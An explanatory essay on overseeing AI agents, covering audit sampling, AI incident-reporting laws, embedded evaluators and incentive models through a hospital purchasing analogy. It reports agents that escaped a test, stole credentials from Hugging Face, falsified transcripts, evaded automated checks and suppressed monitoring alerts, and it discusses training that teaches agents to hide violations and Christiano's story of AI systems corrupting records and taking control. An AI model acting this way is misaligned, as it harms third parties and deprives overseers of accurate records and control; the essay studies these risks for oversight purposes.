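The delay also depends on how often she reads. If she reads the month's orders only on the last day, the average order waits about 15 days, even with a perfect detector. The hospital should read messages to suppliers daily, because a leaked diagnosis becomes harder to contain each day. It can read less urgent records, such as orders for bed linen, less often.

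### Patrols and alarms

The clerk is doing what Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called "police-patrol" oversight in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), a paper on how the US Congress supervises government agencies. In this kind of oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. Congress then responds to the complaints.

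McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress did little patrolling because it had good reasons to prefer alarms, not because it neglected oversight, as critics had claimed. A patrol spends most of its time on conduct that nobody objects to, and it still misses violations outside its sample. With alarms, the people affected do most of the searching at their own expense, and legislators get credit for helping them. Complaints also help to settle what a vague law should forbid, which may be useful to a board whose rule is as vague as "buy cheaply".

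The argument depends on somebody being affected, noticing it, recognising it as a violation and knowing whom to tell. Hugging Face saw the intruders and said so publicly, but it didn't know whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. If the agents' requests had contained an identifier, Hugging Face could have alerted the right people days earlier.

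Nobody at the Medicare portal was in a position to raise an alarm, because the service kept working and patients lost nothing they could see. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's e-mail. The breach was found in a search that began because of an alarm elsewhere. The company's leaders may also receive an alarm and keep it to themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks about an incident involving its agents and a German wiki before the company confirmed it.

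Few people will alert the hospital to the glove order, because the ward got its gloves and the marketplace and the outside seller got paid. The approved suppliers lost a sale and would have good reason to complain, but they can't see the order. The hospital could, for example, send them a weekly list of the marketplace sellers that delivered to its wards, with an address for objections. The suppliers might complain too often, to get rid of a competitor, but a clerk can check a name against the approved list in a minute.

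This won't work for patient data, because a patient can't object to a message she has never heard of, and the supplier who received it may not notice or care. The hospital has to patrol in this case, which is another reason to spend more of the clerk's time on messages than on gloves.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets dealt with fast automated actions and slow explanations well before AI agents existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their level moments earlier, some at a cent or less.

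The two responsible regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their full report on 30 September, 147 days later. They traced the start of the crash to a large investor's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its speed to the volume of trading, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster as other computers traded the same contracts back and forth. Explaining this took months partly because no single record covered the whole market, so the regulators had to collect and combine data from many exchanges and firms.

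The report of September 2010 left the explanation incomplete because it did not identify Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged him with manipulating the market, including on the day itself, by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. Researchers still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

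Within three weeks of the crash, the SEC proposed a remedy, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which is a single database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in US-listed shares and options. Brokers and exchanges must report each day's events by 8 a.m. the next day. Brokers must keep their clocks accurate to within 50 milliseconds, so investigators don't need to estimate times as Wijk and colleagues did. The system links the reports so that a regulator can follow one order from firm to firm, which the hospital can't do once an order has left the marketplace.

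Brokers did not begin reporting to the system until 2020, ten years after the crash. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges replaced the first contractor in 2019. By 2025 the system was taking in hundreds of billions of records on a normal trading day, with a budget of about $250 million a year. Even at 200 billion records a day, that is only about five dollars per million records. The SEC had allowed the exchanges to pass the cost on to brokers, but a federal appeals court overturned that decision in July 2025.

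Opponents have also gone to court over privacy, arguing that the government has no right to collect every investor's trades without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of most individual investors. It relaxed other requirements later that year to save money. Regulators can still follow a customer's orders by a code, but they have to ask the broker who the customer is. This takes longer, but the SEC accepted the delay in return for not keeping millions of people's names in one database.

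## Who is allowed to look, and what must be handed over?

US regulators can follow a share order from firm to firm because the law requires brokers and exchanges to hand over their records. AI developers have far fewer duties of this kind. Most outsiders who examined AI agents' conduct in 2026 did so at a company's invitation and on terms it had agreed to. AI laws mainly specify what developers must write down and which incidents they must report, and only a few give anyone else the right to look.

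### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for two groups. "High-risk" systems are mostly those with uses that the Act lists, such as sorting job applications or emergency patients. General-purpose models with "systemic risk" are, roughly, the most capable ones. The three US state laws cover companies that train the largest models, and reserve their heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These were the main duties in force or enacted in December 2026:

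| Law | What the company must keep or publish | Whom it must tell, and how fast | Who may inspect | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Articles 12, 19, 26, 73) | Automatic logs. The provider and the organisation using the system each keep the logs they control for at least six months | National authorities: within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, 10 after a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities, who can demand logs and sometimes source code | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
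| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Records of serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office, "without undue delay" | The European Commission, which can demand documents and evaluate the model | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework. If the company redacts what it publishes, it keeps the full text for five years | The state's emergency office: within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No routine inspector | January 2026 |
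| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework | The state: within 72 hours | No routine inspector | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and audit results | The state's emergency agency and attorney general: within 72 hours, or an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An independent auditor, once a year | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |

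*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. Article 73 uses the same definition of high-risk systems, so it too will apply to few systems before the new dates. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) gives the New York date, and Wilson Sonsini gives the two stages in Illinois.

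The hospital's purchasing agents would probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, because ordering gloves isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The hospital could then delete the agents' transcripts without breaking the Act, though tax law would still require it to keep the invoices. If a diagnosis leaks, however, the EU's data protection law gives the hospital 72 hours from discovering the breach to tell the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If a clerk finds the leaked message on 20 March, the hospital must tell the authority by 23 March, whether an agent or a person sent it.

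All the fixed deadlines for AI incidents start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that never searches its records can't miss a deadline. In the Medicare case, the 55 days before OpenAI noticed the breach would not have counted. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have run out on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August, both well before OpenAI's e-mail of 10 September. But the notice required by such limits would have gone to a regulator, and none of the AI laws in the table makes a developer tell the organisation whose server its agent entered.

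The Medicare breach might not have counted as an incident. In California, a "critical safety incident" involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Illinois closely follows California's definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An agent that copies credentials from a statistics portal could easily fall outside these definitions.

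The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins (2026) put the maximum in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. OpenAI spends $1 million every two days searching its old records. A public finding that it had broken the law would probably worry the company more than the fine.

The public may not learn much from the incident reports. Illinois officials will report aggregated information about incidents but must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or security, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

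In California, SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct. These bills could make AI auditing more trustworthy, but neither would require developers to give auditors access. In July 2026, the law firm Latham & Watkins found no equivalent of Illinois's audit requirement in California or New York law.

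### A model that never reached the market

The attack on Hugging Face exposes a gap in the European rules. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. But The Next Web points out that this duty begins once a model is on the market, and OpenAI says the main driver of the attack was a research model it never released. Article 2 supports this reading. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents broke out during a test inside the company.

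About 5% of the agents, however, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, so the duty could cover their part in the attack if the model was on the European market at the time. Recital 97, in the Act's introduction, also limits the exception for models that a company uses only internally. The exception applies only if the internal process is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that a model that helps develop next year's products fails that test. But recitals only guide the interpretation of a law and create no duties of their own.

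The harm must also be serious enough to meet the Act's definition, which covers death; serious damage to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Five copied datasets and some stolen credentials don't fit easily into any of these categories. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is more useful here, since it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline for a first report.

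EU incident reporting rules therefore probably cover the 5% of agents that ran on a released model, but not the other 95%. A report on only that 5% would explain little, because the agents that devised the message board ran on the research model. If every agent had run on the research model, the AI Act would probably not have required OpenAI to report anything.

US state laws do better on this point. Illinois requires developers' frameworks to address risks from internal use of their models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and California requires regular summaries of how developers assess such risks. But the laws' weakness is that they set a high threshold for incidents. Under California's definition, whether the company had to report the attack would depend on whether the agents' falsified transcripts and evasion of automated checks showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which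 the company would be the first to judge.

### How an audit works

An auditor first needs criteria, which are the standards she compares her findings against. For the hospital, one criterion could be that every company that shipped goods was on the approved list on the day of the order. She then collects evidence, such as logs, invoices, delivery notes and interviews, and reruns some of the checks herself. She can't examine all 3.65 million orders in a year by hand, so she draws a sample.

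Suppose she wants to conclude, with confidence C, that less than a share q of the orders broke the rule. If she finds no violation, she needs a random sample of at least

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − q)

orders. For 95% confidence and a limit of one in 1,000, that is 2,995 orders, or about 250 hours at five minutes each. The hospital's true rate is one in 10,000, so there is a 74% chance that the sample contains no violation. The auditor would then correctly report that fewer than one order in 1,000 broke the rule. A board might find this reassuring, although the finding allows for up to 3,650 violations a year and the agents did in fact commit 365.

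She should also make clear in her report how much work supports it. Accountants distinguish between reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state positively that the hospital complied in all material respects. For limited assurance, she does less work and states only that she found nothing to suggest otherwise. The two statements sound similar to a non-specialist, so the board should ask which level of assurance the report provides.

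The audit ends with an opinion, which is unqualified if the hospital met the criteria, qualified if it met them apart from a specific problem, and adverse if it failed to meet them. If the auditor couldn't get enough evidence, perhaps because a month of logs is missing, she can disclaim an opinion. Outside reviews of AI companies rarely end with standard opinions like these, so readers have to work out from the text how serious a limitation was.

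### Auditing the procedure and auditing the conduct

Auditors often test whether a procedure was working, because this can take far fewer cases. If 59 randomly chosen orders all went through the hospital's supplier check, the auditor can be 95% confident that the check ran on at least 95% of orders. But 500 orders a day could still go unchecked. More importantly, the glove order did go through the check, which passed it because the marketplace was on the list. An audit of the procedure would miss this violation, but an audit of the agents' conduct would find it by comparing the name on the delivery note with the list.

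Auditing procedures is sometimes better than auditing conduct. An auditor of procedures might discover that nobody on the night shift has the authority to stop an agent, which the hospital can fix before any harm occurs. An auditor reviewing last year's orders would find that weakness only if something had gone wrong at night.

The Illinois audit mainly covers procedures. According to MS Law Group, auditors must examine whether a developer complies with its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from asking companies to document their risk management to asking them to demonstrate that it works.

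That improves on self-reporting, but the developer writes most of the criteria. The law prescribes the framework's topics, yet a company that promises to review "a sample" of its agents' transcripts will pass more easily than one that promises to review them all. A company can also weaken its promises later, though it would have to publish the change within 30 days and justify it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The embarrassment of doing so may prevent the worst changes.

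Outsiders can learn more about a monitoring system by trying to defeat it than by only confirming that it is running. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier that year, with similar results. These tests show what an agent could get past the monitors, but someone still has to search the records to find out whether any agent has got anything past them.

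### Who pays, who chooses and who redacts

The EU's Digital Services Act already sets detailed independence rules for audits of very large online platforms. The platform pays for an annual audit and must give the auditor access to the relevant data and premises. The auditor may not sell the platform other services on the same matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The Illinois law bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor.

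Companies normally pay their own financial auditors, and this doesn't make the audits worthless. It is a more serious problem when an auditor also sells the company other services. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services, so it risked losing far more than the audit fee if it gave a harsh opinion. After Enron collapsed, the United States banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

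Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, raises the same concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture and will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead it. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. An open letter by evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. By that standard, Anthropic should not have chosen Accenture, even if Accenture's staff are honest.

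Non-profit evaluators can refuse developers' money, but they still depend on developers for access. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to turn down payment, but it can't see unreleased models or internal records unless a developer allows it. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says evaluators know that this privileged access "comes at a cost".

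Reuters also describes a dispute over who controls publication. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. But two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve the whole text.

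Giving a company the right to approve an evaluator's report is much worse than giving it the right to redact parts, because a company with approval rights can stop the report. With redaction, readers can at least learn that something is missing, provided the evaluator is allowed to say so. They will still find it hard to judge whether a redaction is justified, because the details of how the company trained a model may be both a trade secret and the explanation of the model's misbehaviour.

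California's rule for published safety documents would help with redacted audit reports. It requires the company to describe and justify what it removed, as far as confidentiality allows, and to keep the full text, so a court could later check whether the justification was honest. Illinois regulators may not see the full audit report either, since MS Law Group's account mentions only redacted versions for them. If so, the auditor may be the only outsider who knows what was removed.

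### What became of the promises of September 2026

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is one page long and voluntary, and Reuters notes that it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could therefore keep this pledge with a very superficial inspection.

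A federal executive order of June 2026 had already created a voluntary review of certain advanced models before their release, according to PPC Land (2026). The voluntary approach could matter in Illinois. State officials there must designate any federal requirements that are at least as strict as the state's own and can count in their place, so an accord that imposes no requirements should not qualify.

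OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had promised more than the accord requires. On 12 September, he pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
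| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether the safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; can't publish what employees said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
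| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal calculations during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This access is useful, and no law forced OpenAI to give it. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. Apollo will assess four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Checking that claim comes close to auditing the models' conduct, and could be the most informative part of the programme if Apollo sees enough of the records. Apollo's terms on redaction are also fairly good, because OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

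But the assessors have less access than employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

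Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the first thing an Illinois auditor would check. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI dictates different terms to each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the objection.

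Employees may also hesitate to speak to assessors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, colleagues who know about a hidden problem now have a reason not to mention it, and assessors can't ask about it unless someone does.

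Anthropic had made less progress on its promise of embedded evaluators in October, when it was still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report. More conventional outside reviews have continued, and METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. These reviews test the company's own account of its risks, so they cover only what that account covers.

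### Should developers have to open their records?

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed how to investigate such incidents, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would track incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and independent researchers would ideally lead in-depth investigations of the most serious ones. The investigators would establish what the agents did, whether the agents deceived people or would have gone further in other circumstances, which training encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would work.

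This requires much more access than the investigators at OpenAI had. It would mean running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers train a model without part of the training data and see how its behaviour changes. This is expensive, but it is probably the best way to show that a particular kind of training caused the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower one first so that the public has the basic facts.

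METR's proposal still needs the company's cooperation. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants a law that makes companies publish agents' transcripts, according to The Next Web. Other critics want an agency with powers like those of air-crash investigators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can enter an accident site, inspect a company's records, test parts and issue subpoenas. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical experts but not lawyers, and the board decides what its report contains. It makes recommendations but can't fine anyone, and it leaves regulation and punishment to others.

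Developers object that outsiders could take trade secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once, and having their own staff watch embedded teams. The bar seems reasonable, but having staff watch the teams could frighten employees into silence. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason not to publish every transcript, which would also expose passwords and other people's data, but it is a weaker reason to stop an investigator from reading them. Crash investigators routinely see confidential aircraft designs, and the law restricts what they may reveal.

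Security is a fair concern too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. An agency with copies of several companies' unreleased models would be a far more attractive target. Investigators can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and taking no models away. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors, which include a secure on-site environment.

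The risk of discouraging disclosure is harder to dismiss. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky. His complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that internal agents were able to suppress monitoring alerts (AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem at every major AI lab. Other companies' lawyers may well conclude that publishing less is safer.

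US law separates aviation accident investigations from lawsuits over liability. Courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, although claimants can still prove their case with other evidence. A similar rule for AI inquiries would remove one reason for companies to resist them.

Voluntary access also discourages investigators from being open. Those who investigated at OpenAI admitted that concern about future invitations had influenced their drafting. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have that concern. For incidents that harm outsiders, this advantage seems to outweigh the developers' objections, provided the law protects trade secrets and keeps the report out of damages suits. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, so there seems to be little reason for OpenAI alone to decide how much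 anyone learns about it.

AI incidents can be harder to notice than air crashes, and a breach like the one at the Medicare portal can stay hidden for months. An AI investigator would therefore need a reporting duty with a lower threshold than California's, and it would have to choose which of the many reported incidents to pursue. Building such an agency would take years. Legislators could start by creating a power to order a company to preserve the logs and models involved in an incident, so that the evidence isn't lost while people decide who may examine it.

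## What happens when systems are selected for looking good at review?

The hospital's violations have been accidents, and about one happens every day whether or not anybody checks. That changes when somebody gains or loses from the result of a review. A company that pays for every violation the hospital discovers has a reason to prevent violations, but also to keep the hospital from discovering them. A developer that trains agents on review results can unintentionally teach them to do both.

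### Paying to check only some reports

Economists studied this problem long before AI agents existed, usually with a lender and a borrower or an employer and a worker. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considered people whose income varies by chance. Each person knows their own income, but anyone else has to pay to verify it, so the people agree in advance which reports to check.

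Suppose a business borrows 100 euros and owes 110 a year later. If the owner pays the 110, the lender doesn't need to know whether the business earned 150 or 200, because the payment is the same either way. If the owner claims to have earned only 60, the lender pays for a check and takes whatever the business has. An owner who earned 200 gains nothing by claiming 60, and the lender pays for checks only in bad years. This is an ordinary loan with bankruptcy, and Townsend offers the cost of checking as one explanation for why such simple debt contracts exist.

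The hospital can copy part of this. If an agent is allowed to pay a higher price when it reports that the cheaper suppliers are out of stock, a reviewer should check that report, because the agent gains from making it. But a borrower who reports a good year has to hand over 110 euros, while an agent that reports "supplier approved" gives up nothing, and any agent that broke the rule would make the same report. If the hospital checked only bad news, it would examine only the agents that admit problems, so it has to check some of the good news at random too. Townsend's lender also learns the borrower's true income for certain once he pays for a check, but the hospital's clerk can't be sure that a check will reveal what the agent did.

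### How much checking deters a violation

Suppose an outside company runs the purchasing agents under a contract that makes it pay the hospital 1,000 euros for each late delivery. An agent can sometimes avoid a late delivery by ordering from an unapproved seller that has the goods in stock, but the company must pay a penalty of 20,000 euros for each violation the hospital discovers.

Let g be the company's gain from a violation, p the probability that the hospital checks the order, d the chance that the check reveals the violation, and F the penalty. The company's average profit from a violation is

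g − p × d × F

so breaking the rule does not pay if

p × d × F ≥ g, or p ≥ g / (d × F).

If a violation gains the company 1,000 euros, the penalty is 20,000 euros and a clerk spots 80% of the violations she reads, then p, the share of orders read, must be at least 1,000 / (0.8 × 20,000), or 6.25%. The hospital would have to read 625 orders a day, which takes 52 hours at five minutes each. Its one clerk reads 100 a day, so the average penalty per violation is 160 euros. With only one clerk, the hospital would need a penalty of 125,000 euros to deter the company.

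| Situation | Share of orders to check | Orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 20,000 euros, clerk spots 80% | 6.25% | 625 |
| Penalty of 40,000 euros, clerk spots 80% | 3.1% | 313 |
| Penalty of 20,000 euros, clerk spots 40% | 12.5% | 1,250 |
| Penalty of 20,000 euros, company hides violations and clerk spots 10% | 50% | 5,000 |

Raising the penalty has limits, even though it looks like the cheapest option. A small company may go bankrupt before it pays, and a court may refuse to enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the harm. A careful company would also charge more to cover the risk of being penalized for an honest mistake like the glove order.

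A larger penalty also makes hiding violations more valuable. If the hospital checks 6.25% of orders and the company can cut the clerk's chance of catching a violation from 80% to 10%, the company saves an average of 0.0625 × 0.7 × 20,000 = 875 euros in penalties per violation. It will pay for any method of hiding that costs less than that, perhaps having its agents write vaguer records. The hospital would be wise to penalise a missing or unreadable record as heavily as a violation.

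### What a penalty means for an AI system

An agent has no money to lose, so a fine can affect it only through people. The company that pays the fine can change the agent's instructions, restrict its permissions or replace the model. Fining the company is probably the most useful kind of penalty, because the company can fix the cause.

Developers can also penalise a model directly during training. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring actions more likely. Suppose on-time delivery through an unvetted seller scores 1 point and a discovered violation loses 20. As before, if reviewers check fewer than 6.25% of the orders, violations score better on average than late deliveries, so training makes violations more common. This happens even if the model doesn't calculate the odds and has no information about the review.

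Above that threshold, training should reduce the violations that reviewers can recognise, but it may do so in either of two ways. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a system that damages a server and gets a low score. The system might learn not to damage servers, or it might learn to make sure that no person ever flags the damage. Both avoid the low score, and he thinks it is very unclear which one training would produce. His examples of hiding include flattering the reviewer, writing code that interferes with the reviewer's tests, creating elaborate false logs, and altering a server so that nobody can find out afterwards what happened.

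Hiding can also spread without any training. Suppose the hospital tries out 100 versions of an agent, ten of which sometimes order from unvetted sellers. Its review catches eight of the ten, and the hospital drops them. The share of bad versions falls from 10% to 2.2% (2 of 92), but the review now finds no violations because it can't detect the two that remain. Repeating the same review won't help, and if those two versions also deliver fastest, the hospital may well give them more orders.

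### Effort moves to what people measure

A review can distort an agent's work even if nobody breaks a rule or hides anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wrote *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* partly to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their workers respond strongly to incentives. In their model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure some better than others. Paying for the tasks that are easier to measure draws the worker's attention away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend less time on curiosity and clear writing, which the test doesn't cover.

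Suppose the purchasing agent has 20 steps for each order and can use each one either to compare prices or to vet the order by finding out who will ship the goods. A step used on prices earns 1 point, because the daily report includes the price. A step used on vetting avoids a loss of 20 points, but only if somebody checks the order. One clerk checks 1% of orders, so a vetting step is worth an average of 0.2 points, and training will push the agent to use all 20 steps on prices. Vetting is worth more than comparing prices only if the hospital checks more than 5% of orders.

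The hospital could instead reward low prices less, which is equivalent to moving towards a fixed wage. Another remedy from this line of work is to give easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers. The hospital could have one agent find the cheapest offer and another, whose score doesn't depend on the price, vet the seller.

Economic models of this kind usually assume that the employer knows every action the worker could take, which is a bigger limitation for AI than for teachers. A school knows that a teacher can neglect writing, but the hospital may not know that an agent can enter the marketplace's name in the field for the shipping company. The models show what follows if such an action exists and earns a reward, but the hospital can't use them to find out whether it does.

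### A story in which nobody reports any trouble

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, carried this reasoning much further in a short story he wrote in 2021. It runs as follows:

1. AI systems run factories, warehouses and investment funds, and design their own successors. People can no longer judge a factory design or an investment by reading about it, so they judge the results, such as sales and bank balances.
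2. Some systems cheat. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after corrupting the communications out of it, so that everything appears to be fine.
3. People correct each failure. They penalise an adviser whenever a fraud comes to light, even much later, and they watch the city by satellite as well. The systems learn that nothing may look suspicious next year either.
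4. People audit the auditors and add many more cameras and sensors. AI systems increasingly design, build and maintain this equipment. By every available measure, people become richer, healthier and safer.
5. AI watchdogs explain what could still go wrong, and for a time their warnings lead to real repairs. Eventually people can't tell true warnings from false ones. Some auditors never find a problem, and others always find one but can't demonstrate it in a way that anybody understands.
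6. The systems take control of the sensors, communications and data centres and replace the records with good news. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene, and no report ever mentions it.

The people in the story act reasonably. Penalising a fraud that emerges a year later is better than ignoring it, and a satellite is harder to fool than a telephone line. But each correction removes only the failures that the new sensors can detect, just as the hospital's review removed only eight of the ten bad versions. The systems end up aiming to keep any trouble from ever being recorded. They usually do this by preventing trouble, until they can control the records instead.

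The argument needs several premises. People must have no way to judge the systems' decisions except by their results, and competition must make it too damaging to stop using systems that nobody understands. In the story, a country that shut them down would fall behind its rivals militarily. Training on results must produce systems that aim at good records rather than at what the records are supposed to show. The systems must be able to corrupt the records, which is easier if they also maintain the sensors. Many systems must do so at about the same time, because otherwise the honest ones would warn people. Finally, extensive research must fail to find a better way to train them.

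Christiano doesn't present the story as his best guess. He expected that AI would be somewhat easier to align than in the story and that society would handle it less competently, but that the outcome would be better. He also thinks one of the story's least realistic features is that every system ends up with exactly the aim its training rewarded. In his talk, he calls failures of this kind plausible and says that, if they are a real problem, clear experimental evidence will probably come first.

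The first premise doesn't hold for the glove order, because anybody can read the name on the box. It holds better for a new AI model's training code or a trading strategy that depends on next year's electricity prices. A hospital that buys supplies is therefore in much less danger than a company that lets AI systems design and test other AI systems.

### Telling a good outcome from a good-looking record

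*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report that Christiano wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the central difficulty with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system can predict what the vault's cameras will show under any plan, and people choose a plan whose predicted video looks good. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras. The video would look the same as if the diamond were still there, even though the system may need to represent the theft internally to predict that video.

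To find out whether the diamond is still there, developers could train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions, on cases where people know the right answer. But a reporter that works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer, would do just as well in those cases as one that answers according to what the system itself represents about the diamond. The two differ only when the video fools people, and in those cases people can't supply the correct answers for training. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider many training methods and describe a way each could fail.

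Imperfect reviewers make this worse. Suppose the clerk reviews a month of orders that includes 30 violations, and the hospital trains a reporter on her verdicts. She recognises 24 of the violations and marks the other six as fine. A reporter that always gives the true answer disagrees with her on those six, so it scores lower than one that imitates her and matches all of her verdicts. If the hospital keeps the reporter with the better score, it will keep the imitator.

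The hospital can avoid this problem for gloves by collecting better answers, for example from the delivery notes in the warehouse. The problem is serious when no better evidence exists, or when another AI system produces it. A reporter might still be honest, because answering from its own information may be easier to learn than imitating a person. Nobody has shown that this happens reliably, and people can't tell from the training score whether it has happened.

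### Objections to the story

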